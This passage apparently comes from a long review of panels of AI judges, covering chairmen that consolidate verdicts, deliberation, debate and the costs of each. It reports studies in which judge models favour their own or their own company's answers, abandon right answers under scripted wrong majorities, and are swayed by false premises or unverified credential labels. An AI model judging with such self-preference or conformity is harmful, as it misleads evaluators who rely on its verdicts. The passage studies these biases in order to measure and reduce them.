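GPT-5.4 did even better when Wang and colleagues gave it a simpler prompt from Hard2Verify, which asks for a verdict on each step. It scored 85.3, higher than any panel in their study. They kept their own prompt because it also asks for severity ratings and evidence. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that an evaluator should try rewording a strong judge's instructions before building a panel around it.

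With consolidation, the panels without GPT-5.4 gained much more, beating their own best judges by 7.6 to 13.9 points. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that a panel of open-weight models significantly outperformed Opus, Sonnet and Gemini. That comparison is accurate but leaves out GPT-5.4, which no open-weight panel beat on this dataset.

In another panel, the three judges were separate runs of gpt-oss-120b and the chairman was the same model, so its score as chairman can be compared directly with its scores alone. The individual runs scored 67.3, 67.9 and 69.3. As chairman, with all three sets of findings, the model scored 80.3, so reading the findings clearly helped it, by at least 11 points. But the union of the three runs scored 80.2, so the chairman did about as well as a program that kept every finding. Deliberation scored 82.3.

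A panel of three runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a weaker model, scored 72.5 with deliberation and 73.5 with the union.

Results were similar on the second dataset, DeltaBench, which contains long reasoning traces on science, coding and general questions. On 1,226 of these traces, three runs of gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 with deliberation, 61.7 with the union and 54.0 with a majority vote. GPT-5.4 alone scored 61.8. The study reports no consolidation score for this dataset.

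### How much the choice of chairman matters

Wang and colleagues also kept the judges' findings fixed and changed only the model serving as chairman or moderator. For the two open-weight panels, this changed consolidation scores by up to 6.4 and 6.1 points, and deliberation scores by up to 3.7 and 2.6 points.

These ranges are larger than most of the differences between a chairman and the union. A weak chairman can discard much of what the judges found. With Qwen3.6-27B as chairman of the small and medium panel, consolidation scored about 73.5, well below the 79.4 for the union and 80.5 for deliberation.

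A blind moderator needs different skills. MiniMax M3 was the worst judge on the large open-weight panel, scoring 50.4 alone, but the panel got its best deliberation score, 82.3, with M3 as moderator. Gemma 4 31B scored only 51.3 as a judge but was the best moderator for the other panel. The moderator never examines the solution, so its ability to find mathematical errors may not matter much. A chairman that consolidates does examine the solution, which may be why the choice of chairman matters more.

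So an evaluator can't safely pick a chairman from a ranking of judges and has to test candidates in the role. The scores in the main table didn't benefit from such a search, since the researchers later found better moderators for both open-weight panels than the ones they used there.

### What the chairman costs

For the 200 solutions, Wang and colleagues compared the cost of Claude Opus 4.6 with that of the panel of three gpt-oss-120b runs.

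| | Opus 4.6 alone | Panel, consolidation | Panel, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 200 | 800 | 2,173 |
| Tokens | 4.2 million | 14.3 million | 31.9 million |
| Cost | $79.13 | $6.50 | $12.35 |
| Balanced F1 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

The panel was more accurate than Opus 4.6, and it was cheaper because gpt-oss-120b cost $0.62 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.6. A union of the three runs would have been as accurate as consolidation and even cheaper, at 600 calls. The study gives no cost for GPT-5.4, the single model that a buyer would most want to compare with the panel.

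The researchers also did not compare the methods using equal compute. Deliberation used almost 11 calls per solution. The same number of calls could have produced eleven independent sets of findings, combined using a threshold of perhaps two or three flags. Wang and colleagues list a test with matched compute as future work. Until someone runs it, the two points that deliberation gained over the union on this panel could come from the debate or just from the extra compute. Deliberation is also slow, because the judges have to speak in turn.

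### Choosing which verdicts to trust

In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) used models to filter another judge's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini first judged 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, each with one objectively better answer, and was right on 61.7%. Other models then rated each judgement from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and logical soundness, and the researchers kept those that scored above 4.5. All the models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

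The researchers compared several ways to combine ratings from two meta-judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Method | Share of kept judgements that were right |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini rates its own judgements | 68.9% |
| Discussion, then a summarising model | 65.4% |
| Discussion, then a vote | 72.6% |
| Average of two independent ratings | 75.6% |
| Vote on two independent ratings | 77.3% |

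The summarising model is the closest equivalent to a chairman. It read the question, the answers, the judgement and both ratings, then issued the final scores. Adding it lowered the result by 7.2 points, to below that of a single model. Li and colleagues suggest that it had too much information to handle.

These percentages, however, measure precision (the share of kept judgements that were right), not accuracy, and the paper does not give how many judgements each method kept. A method that kept ten easy judgements and discarded the other 340 could score 100%. Some of the figures may come from very few cases, since the vote's 85.71% on coding questions matches six out of seven.

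The vote also had the advantage of being stricter. With two meta-judges, "more than half" means both, so a judgement passed only if each rated it above 4.5. Averaging lets through every judgement that passes the vote, plus some that fail it, such as one rated 5.0 and 4.2. The vote's 1.7-point lead might show only that a stricter filter keeps better judgements.

This study is therefore weak evidence against a chairman. But it shows that adding a model at the end can make a panel's output worse, which is another reason to test the summarising step separately from the discussion before it.

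### Does debate improve on a vote?

Debate resembles deliberation without a moderator. The models usually revise their answers over one or more rounds, and a vote on the final answers decides the result. Researchers can isolate the effect of the debate by comparing that result with a vote on the first answers.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) did this with five copies of a small 2024 model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on seven tasks, mostly maths and multiple-choice questions. The table gives average accuracy, using the best result from two, three or five rounds for each kind of debate.

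| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate in which every copy reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate in which each copy reads only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate with a central agent | 66.7% | 60.9% |

The central agent merged the other copies' answers in each round, much as a chairman would. With both models, it did worse than one copy alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, most of the loss came from maths. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the central agent at most 55%. On three of the five tasks outside maths, the central agent was slightly more accurate than the vote after two rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was less accurate than the vote on all seven tasks.

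Only one of the seven tasks, predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, involved judging. Debate without a central agent usually beat the vote on that task. With Llama 3.1 8B, its best score was 54.0%, against 49.7% for the vote. But guessing would score about 50%, so these models could hardly do the task. The experiment is better evidence about answering questions than about judging.

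Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of support for each possible answer and adds one point to an answer's tally each time it reads that answer. Suppose an agent starts with six points for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, on average three are right and two are wrong. Its tally becomes nine to six, which is still 60%.

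An individual debate can shift belief in either direction, but the expected belief stays the same. With five such agents answering independently, a vote on their first answers is right 68% of the time. The debate result assumes that agents count answers without assessing the arguments for them. A judge that can recognise a correct argument would break that assumption, and debate could then help.

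### A debate that beat the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proved the opposite result under different assumptions. In their model, at least one judge starts with correct reasoning, and the other judges can recognise that it fits the task better than the alternatives. Debate then spreads this reasoning and beats a vote on the judges' first answers.

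The proof also assumes that the judges' answers are independent once they share an interpretation of the task. The researchers acknowledge that this may fail if judges copy one another or share strong biases. The proof does not cover items on which every judge starts out wrong for the same reason.

The two proofs are consistent because they describe different kinds of judge. Which one applies in practice depends on whether real models respond more to good arguments or to the number of opponents.

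In experiments presented at NeurIPS, Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds. They tested five language and vision models, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six datasets. Debate beat the majority vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. The gains were mostly small. Debate led by an average of 0.3 percentage points across all 22 comparisons, and the error ranges overlapped in every comparison it won.

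The results varied by task and model, though. On the four datasets that test judging directly, debate was ahead by 1.2 points on average. It helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on all six datasets, with the largest gain on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.8%. LLMBar asks judges to decide which of two answers follows an instruction better. The largest loss was on the reasoning questions of BIG-Bench, where Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0%. Perhaps Gemini was better at recognising a sound argument, but one model is too few to establish that.

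After two rounds of debate on JudgeBench, the seven copies were either all correct or all wrong on most items. Debate therefore removes the disagreement that an evaluator could have used to spot difficult items.

The debates used more computation than the vote. The vote used seven answers, while a ten-round debate used at least 70. An early-stopping rule ended most debates after four to seven rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point, but these shorter debates still used several times as many calls as the vote. The rule tracks how many judges are right in each round, so an evaluator would need labelled items to set it. A vote among 30 or 40 answers would have been a fairer comparison, although more copies of one model would probably have repeated many of the same errors.

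### Debate can make judges less consistent

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested panels and debates for consistency instead of accuracy. The judges compared every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. The instability score is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changed when the order was reversed. Six models of different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while a single model wrote all six in the hard set.

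Two panels of three judges were each slightly more stable than their best member. A panel of strong models had an instability of 0.067 on the easy set and 0.245 on the hard set, compared with 0.072 and 0.250 for its best judge. A panel of weaker models had 0.116 and 0.400, compared with 0.133 and 0.415 for its best judge.

Debate, by contrast, usually increased instability. The researchers used ChatEval, the 2023 debate system, with copies of one model in roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist. With Qwen3-4B, instability rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard one. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking did not reduce instability to the level of a single judge.

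With the larger Qwen3-30B, debate made results worse on the easy set but appeared to improve them on the hard set, where instability fell from 0.649 to 0.518. That improvement is doubtful, because the same paper's main results give Qwen3-30B an instability of 0.413 on the hard set when it judges alone, which is better than the 0.518 with debate.

This is evidence about reliability, not validity. It is also only indirect evidence about chairmen, because neither the panels nor the debates had one.

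### Training a model to combine answers

Most of the chairmen in these experiments were ordinary models with a prompt, but Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically for the role in *The Majority is not always right*. Their aggregator, AggLM, reads eight solutions to a mathematical problem and writes its own final solution. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct.

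The test covered four mathematics contests with 30 problems each. The eight solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B, and the aggregator was a trained version of the same model.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Trained aggregator | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |

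Without training, the aggregator did worse than the vote on two contests and barely beat it on the other two. With training, it beat the vote on all four. On three of them, it did better with eight solutions than the vote did with sixteen, which is closer to a comparison at equal compute.

The training data had to include problems that the majority got right. When Zhao and colleagues trained the aggregator only on cases where the majority was wrong, it had no chance to learn when to keep the majority answer, and it scored 64.2% on AIME 2024, below the vote. Training on a mixture of both kinds worked best.

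The aggregator also did not need to be stronger than the models whose answers it read. It was built from Qwen3-1.7B, which solves only 22% of the HMMT 2024 problems alone, but it raised accuracy on them from 44.6% to 53.0% when the solutions came from the larger Qwen3-8B. A weak model can apparently learn to recognize a good solution that it could not have produced itself.

These results come from solving problems, not judging, and the method needs a correct answer to reward. A chairman that decides whether a program works could be trained the same way. For essays or advice, the reward would have to come from human labels, and the chairman would learn any mistakes in those labels.

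### The experiments side by side

| Study | Task | Main comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, consolidation | Finding faulty steps in maths solutions | Majority vote, union, best judge | Beat the majority on all four mixed panels and the union on one; 0.7 points below GPT-5.4 alone |
| Wang and colleagues, deliberation | Same | Same | Beat the majority on all four and the union on three; 0.5 points above GPT-5.4 alone |
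| Li and colleagues | Filtering verdicts on pairs of answers | Discussion with and without a summarising model | The summarising model lowered precision from 72.6% to 65.4% |
| Choi and colleagues | Mostly maths and multiple-choice questions | Vote on first answers, one copy alone | The central agent averaged at least 10 points below the vote |
| Hu and colleagues | Judging and question answering | Vote among seven copies | Debate won 15 of 22 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.3 points |
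| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Consistency on pairs of answers | Best judge for panels, one copy for debates | Panels were slightly more consistent; debates were usually less consistent |
| Zhao and colleagues | Solving contest maths | Majority vote, untrained aggregator | The trained aggregator beat the vote on all four contests, the untrained one on two |

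## How does a chairman go wrong?

A chairman can copy the majority it was supposed to check, favour a judge for reasons unrelated to the evidence, or make the same mistake as the judges. Even an accurate chairman makes every disputed result depend on one model. Much of the evidence for these failures is indirect, because most of the experiments tested models that answered questions after reading the answers of scripted "peers", a task similar to a chairman's.

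### Four biases, with and without a chairman

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, did test chairmen. They used four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output), so their figures are dated. Each judge scored two chatbot answers, and the answer with the higher score won. The researchers then changed the prompt in one of four ways:

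- They swapped the order of the answers, to test for position bias.
- They lengthened the second answer without making it much better, to test for verbosity bias.
- They added a sentence claiming that most people preferred one of the answers, to test for bandwagon bias.
- They told the judge to reason through the task before assessing the answers. They call any resulting change chain-of-thought bias.

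The consistency rate is the share of the $N$ pairs on which the verdict stayed the same:

$$CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(y_i = y_i^{\text{modified}}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the verdict on pair $i$ with the original prompt, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. A judge that keeps 394 of 480 verdicts has a consistency rate of 0.82.

Three of the models took turns as chairman, each reading the verdicts of two to four judges in shuffled order. In "select" mode the chairman picked one of those verdicts, and in "conclude" mode it wrote its own. For comparison, the researchers ran debates in which a critic challenged a judge, which could then revise its verdict. The table shows how much consistency changed, in percentage points, relative to the same model judging alone.

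| Change to the prompt | Chairman | One round of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | +0.1 | −9.4 |
| Second answer lengthened | −1.1 | −8.4 |
| "Most people prefer" one answer | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| Reasoning first | −2.0 | −11.1 |
| Average | −1.4 | −8.3 |

The chairmen's average drop is small but statistically significant. The drop in debates is much larger, and two more rounds did not reverse it. The critics' instructions may explain part of the drop in debates, because they encouraged critics to disagree with the judge.

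In their introduction, Ma and colleagues say that "conclude" mode reduces bias more than "select" mode. Their own statistical test does not support this, since the two modes differed by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

Panel size seemed to matter more. Chairmen with two judges were about two points less consistent than a single judge, while chairmen with three or four judges were about as consistent as one. But the distilled Qwen model sat on every panel, and it was on average the least consistent of the four when judging alone. It made up half of a two-judge panel and a quarter of a four-judge panel, so larger panels may have done better because this judge had less influence. With four judges and "conclude" mode, chairmen were significantly more consistent than a single judge when the answers were swapped (p = 0.046), but this was one of 24 such tests, and one or two would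 be expected to reach that level by chance.

These figures measure reliability, not accuracy. A judge that changes its verdict after reasoning, for example, may have corrected a mistake. The study shows that a chairman disturbs verdicts much less than a debate does, but it didn't include a majority vote, so it can't show whether a chairman is more or less biased than a vote.

### Following the majority

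A chairman that copies the majority wastes money but does no worse than a vote. Partial deference is harder to notice. Suppose the majority is right on 65 of 100 split items. A chairman that judged them independently would override it 25 times, correcting 20 verdicts and corrupting 5, so the panel would be right on 80. If reading the votes makes the chairman drop 60% of both its right and its wrong overrides, it corrects 8 verdicts and corrupts 2, and the panel is right on only 71.

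Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured how often models abandon a right answer in this way. They gave nine sets of questions to 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, they asked it again in a new conversation, after showing it the answers of seven scripted participants, who gave only letters without reasons. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average.

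The researchers then let some of the seven give the correct answer. The table shows how often models of each size still adopted a wrong answer on the eight question sets with full results.

| Correct participants out of seven | 3–4 billion | 7–14 billion | 27–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
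| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

A chairman that receives only split items never faces a unanimous panel. In the rows closest to a 2–1 vote, those with two or three correct participants, the largest models rarely gave up a right answer. A single correct participant made no clear difference on average, but it made five of the smaller models more likely to adopt the wrong answer.

The low rates for large models may not hold on disputed items, which are harder than average. The models followed the majority most on the questions they found hardest. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, even Qwen2.5-72B adopted the unanimous wrong answer at least 32% of the time.

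A model's size is also an unreliable guide to whether it will resist a wrong majority. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested four models on facts that take two steps to find, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After each model answered, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. In cases where the model had first answered correctly, Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, and the much larger Qwen3.6-27B 39%. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model tested with a different prompt format, switched 90% of the time.

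In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), following others caused more errors than it corrected. The study gave four small models 2,500 questions, then showed them the answers of six scripted peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six were wrong. Six correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%, a much smaller change. Qu and colleagues caution that the comparison is uneven because the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons that could have helped the model understand those questions.

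These results carry over to a chairman only in part. The scripted peers were wrong by design, whereas a real majority is right more often than not, so it deserves some weight. A chairman usually reads reasons as well as labels, and it is told to assess the verdicts. The models in these studies were also much weaker than the frontier models now used as chairmen. The studies show that repeated answers can sway a model even when they come with no evidence, but their percentages do not predict how often a chairman will defer to the majority.

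### Does it help to judge before reading the votes?

Soffer and colleagues recommend that each model commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Following this advice, a chairman would judge the item first, then read the panel's verdicts and decide whether to change its own.

Ni and Zou's data are relevant to this procedure, although they did not test chairmen. They repeated their experiment with the model's first answer hidden, and again with the model answering for the first time after its peers. The table shows how often each model gave the peers' wrong answer.

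| | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Answering first helped the first three models a great deal, as long as their answers stayed in the prompt. Llama did worse when its answer stayed in the prompt, and nobody has explained why. These comparisons were exploratory, and the prompts for the last column also differed in wording. An evaluator who wants a chairman to judge first should therefore keep its first verdict in the prompt and test whether this helps that particular model.

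The evaluator should also separately save the chairman's first verdict, which the votes cannot have influenced. Comparing it with the final verdict shows how often the chairman changed its answer after reading the votes. But the first verdict cannot fully replace the final one, because the chairman reached it without reading the judges' evidence.

Asking models for reasoning has more mixed results. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, telling models to explain their reasoning cut the rate at which they followed a unanimous wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning helped against six wrong peers but not when the peers were divided, which is the situation a chairman faces. Asking the models to reflect on their answer made them less likely to change it, so they also kept more of their wrong answers.

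A chairman can still follow the majority when the judges' names are removed. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small models by inserting the line "The answer is B" six times without attributing it to anyone, with B standing for the wrong option that the model rated most likely. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Rewording each line made almost no difference.

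A chairman might react to repetition, so when two judges give the same reason in different words, their agreement may look like stronger evidence than it is. Showing the chairman each distinct reason only once would reduce the repetition, but this remedy is untested. It also hides the vote count, which is real evidence when the judges are independent.

A chairman may agree with the majority without having been persuaded by it. Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is disposed to produce. When three of the four models could see their own first answer but gave their peers' answer instead, their activity still clearly represented the country or city that led to the correct answer. In the two Qwen models, strengthening that signal sometimes restored the correct answer. But reading answers from the models' activity is not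 yet a useful remedy. In real debates among copies of each model, a vote on these hidden answers was no more accurate after the first round than a vote on the stated ones.

### Favouring its own company's model

A chairman could be biased towards an answer that its own model wrote, or towards a verdict from a judge made by the same company. There is stronger evidence for the first bias.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers to 500 prompts. They compared each model's win rate under its own judgement with its average win rate across the judges. GLM-4-Flash won 34% of comparisons when it was the judge and about 18% on average, a relative increase of 90%. GPT-4o's win rate was 38% lower than its average, also in relative terms, when it was the judge. Self-preference therefore varies greatly between models, and some have the opposite bias.

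Nothing in that experiment shows that a chairman favours a judge from its own family. Soffer and colleagues come closer in one version of their test, where they told each model its own family and labelled the seven participants as either members of that family or GPT models. The tested models followed a unanimous wrong majority in 13.3% of cases without labels, 6.9% when the participants were labelled as GPT models, and 16.4% when they were labelled as members of the model's own family. The increase from 13.3% to 16.4% was not statistically significant.

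The labels mattered more when one participant gave the correct answer. When the six wrong participants were labeled as models from their own family and the correct one as a GPT model, the tested models chose the wrong answer 21.6% of the time. With the labels reversed, they chose it 3.2% of the time. The participants' answers were the same in both cases. A chairman that knows the judges' names might therefore dismiss a correct dissent because another company's model wrote it.

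What the models had learned about GPT models can't fully explain this, because arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had similar effects. Most of the effects shrank or disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Anonymising the judges removes the labels that caused these differences, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which large models favoured their own answers more when names were hidden than when shown.

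Anonymising also means withholding credentials, which is probably wise unless the evaluator has measured them. Soffer and colleagues added short labels to the prompt that the models had no way of checking. The models followed the wrong majority 19.6% of the time when it was labelled as safety-trained or safety-audited, and 6.2% of the time when it was labelled as lacking those credentials.

A better protection is a chairman from a company that made neither the judges nor the systems being tested. This is hard to arrange when a few companies make most of the strongest models. On the panel that Hamdi and colleagues used for failed engineering code, the chairman and one of the three judges came from OpenAI, although the chairman did not see the judges' names.

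Zhang and colleagues also tested a statistical correction, using a small neural network trained to bring the judges' scores closer together. The network compares each answer with what the judge itself would have written and adjusts the result. It raised the average correlation between the judges' rankings and human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts. The method corrects rankings built from many comparisons, so it would be of little direct use to a chairman deciding a single item.

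### Preferring the more persuasive reason

On the museum question, Judges 1 and 2 might each write a confident paragraph about the museum's history, while Judge 3 writes one line quoting the museum's website. If length or fluency sways the chairman, it will side with Judges 1 and 2 even though only Judge 3 gave evidence.

Ma and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they added a judge without position bias to the panel. They made this judge by applying PINE to an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. PINE changes how a model processes text so that the order of the answers cannot affect its verdict. The judge helped as a critic in debates. GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers changed places reached 0.831 on one of the two datasets after three rounds, up from 0.793 when it judged alone.

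Adding Qwen 1.5, the least biased judge, to a chairman's panel made little difference. The chairmen chose its verdict less often than they would have by picking at random. Ma and colleagues suggest that the chairmen preferred verdicts with more compelling explanations, but did not test this. They also point out that Qwen 1.5 was older than the other models, so its verdicts may have been worse. The result still shows that a chairman won't necessarily recognise the least biased judge on its panel.

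Ni and Zou provide stronger evidence that a wrong reason can persuade a model. In some trials, the three agents supported their wrong answer with the false premise that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy, whose capital is Rome. In others, they gave the right country but the wrong capital.

| | Wrong answer only | False premise, then wrong answer | True premise, then wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 8% | 0% |
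| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 49% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 97% | 8% |

The false premise made three of the four models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, even though each had already identified the true one. Starting from a true premise made the wrong answer much less persuasive to three of them, perhaps because the mistake was easier to spot. The statements also differed in length and content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

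An evaluator can ask every judge for a reason in the same short format, such as one sentence plus a quotation or a line number. This limits how much a judge can gain from writing at length, but it won't expose a false premise. To expose one, the chairman needs the source itself, or software that checks whether the quotation appears in it. These precautions are reasonable, but the studies discussed here did not test them.

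### Reacting to the order of the verdicts

The three models that Ma and colleagues used as chairmen changed 18% to 21% of their own verdicts when two answers swapped places. A model sensitive to the order of answers may also be sensitive to the order of the judges' verdicts. The researchers shuffled the verdicts to guard against this but did not measure how much the order mattered.

Shuffling the verdicts doesn't by itself make an order-sensitive chairman more accurate. In the extreme case, the chairman always adopts the first verdict it reads. If the majority is right on 80% of 2–1 splits, shuffling puts a majority verdict first two times in three, so the chairman is right on 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60% of those splits, 20 percentage points below the majority vote.

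A stricter remedy is to call the chairman twice, with the verdicts in opposite orders, and accept an override only if it appears both times. In the extreme case above, no override would be accepted, because the dissenting verdict cannot come first in both lists. The share of items on which the two calls disagree also indicates how sensitive the chairman is to order. Because the second call doubles the chairman's computation, an evaluator can run this check on a sample before deciding whether to use it for every item.

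### Repeating the judges' mistake

Shuffling and anonymising don't correct an error that the chairman shares with the majority. If both favour longer answers, the chairman will confirm the majority's mistake even after reviewing the arguments fairly. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, other models repeated about 95% of a judge's most confident errors.

Zhang and colleagues found that self-preference pushes different judges in different directions, so much of it cancels out when many judges' results are averaged. But they warn that if most judges prefer wordy answers, the consensus will have the same bias. A chairman chosen for its agreement with the panel would have it too.

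To look for shared errors, an evaluator can take labelled items that the majority got wrong and count how often each candidate chairman, judging alone, gives the same wrong verdict. The most accurate model overall is not always the best candidate.

Giving the chairman information that the judges did not have may help more than choosing a different model. In Shu's experiment with computer programs, the extra vote came from running some of the tests, which do not repeat a language model's mistakes about code. A chairman that can run a program or open a source has a similar advantage if it uses the result.

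### One model behind every disputed result

A chairman's bias affects the score in proportion to the share of items the chairman decides. If the panel splits on a third of the items, and the chairman passes its own company's answers on those items nine percentage points too often, that company's score rises by three points.

One biased judge on a three-judge panel can distort the score almost as much as a biased chairman. Its vote decides the result whenever the other two disagree. If each judge is equally often the lone dissenter, this happens on two thirds of the split items, so the same nine-point bias raises the score by two points. The main difference is that the judges' biases may partly cancel out, while nothing offsets the chairman's. A chairman can also decide a large share of the cases, as on Hamdi and colleagues' panel, where one model settled 58% of them.

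The choice of chairman can therefore change the results considerably. In the Reasoning Jury experiments, replacing the chairman moved scores by up to 6.4 points even though the judges' findings stayed the same. The models that Ni and Zou tested followed a wrong majority in 8% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, so an evaluator who changes the chairman may unknowingly replace a model that rarely follows a wrong majority with one that usually does.

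Rerunning the disputed items with a second chairman from another company shows how much the results depend on the choice of chairman. If both chairmen produce the same ranking of the tested systems, the ranking is less likely to reflect one model's bias, although the two may share errors. The evaluator could also accept only the overrides that both chairmen make. This would prevent some overrides of correct majority verdicts, but it would also lose corrections that only one chairman makes.

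Having the chairman stand aside when its own company's system is being tested is less satisfactory, because different systems would then be assessed under different chairmen. The same problem arises when judges stand aside.

### What a chairman can learn from a lone dissenter

The best argument for accepting these risks is that a chairman can act on evidence that a vote discards, such as Judge 3's quotation in the museum example.

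The conformity experiments do not count against this argument, because in most of them the correct participant gave an answer without an explanation. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, it did not help the average model when one participant in seven gave the correct letter and nothing else. Qu and colleagues suggest that correct peers helped so little because they gave no explanation, and recommend that systems verify peers' answers instead of just counting them.

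An evaluator could allow an override only when the dissenting judge cites something that software or the chairman can check. Suppose the majority is right on 80 of 100 split items, and the dissenter is right on the other 20. If the dissenter on 10 of those 20 items quotes a source that contains the quotation and settles the question, overriding the majority on those 10 makes the panel right on 90 items.

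Some genuine quotations will still mislead the chairman, as the museum's would if it referred to a new wing. If 4 of the 80 mistaken dissenters mislead the chairman with such a quotation, the panel is right on 86 items instead of 90. The rule still beats the vote by six items, and a person can check the quotation behind each override. The rule would not help on tasks such as rating the tone of a reply, where a dissenting judge may be right but has nothing to quote.

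## Are adjudicated verdicts more valid or only more settled?

A chairman that returns one verdict per disputed item always removes the disagreement, whether its verdicts are right or wrong. If three judges split on 200 of 1,000 items, an evaluator could toss a coin for each of those 200 and also have one verdict for every item. Complete agreement after adjudication is therefore not evidence that the verdicts are valid.

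The evaluator might instead compare the judges' original verdicts with the final ones. But the final verdicts come partly from the judges, so the two will often match anyway. If the coin decided the split items, the average judge would match the final verdict on all 800 unanimous items and half of the rest, or 90% overall. Running the chairman again tests only its reliability, and a chairman that always chose the verdict with the longest reason would be just as consistent.

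### Judges that agree more with one another than with people

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, measured how closely AI judges agreed with each other and with people on the same material. They asked GPT-5.4 to analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A proper analysis has four steps, including deciding whether a restriction was lawful and whether it was proportionate. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had handled each step, using the court's reasoning as the standard. The students rated analyses of 22 cases.

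The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can also account for how far apart two scores are. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Yet each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

The students' low alpha complicates this conclusion. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and Raina and colleagues explain that nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale, which left little variation to agree about. The low alpha also limits how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with the students' average. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that measured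 exactly what the students were trying to measure would correlate with their average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. This rough calculation suggests that GPT-5.5, at 0.33, did fairly well and Claude Opus 4.7, at 0.16, did not. The judges and the students also agreed on how to rank the three prompts that the researchers had given GPT-5.4.

Still, nobody could have learned any of this from the judges' alpha, because it would have been 0.41 even if the students had disagreed with the judges about every case.

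*Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) takes a more favourable view of agreement among models. It examines three human evaluations of text-writing systems, each of which other researchers had repeated twice. In every case, one repeat confirmed the original result and the other contradicted it. Panels of older models agreed strongly with one another, with the original and with the repeat that confirmed it. Huidrom and Belz infer that the contradictory repeat was probably wrong.

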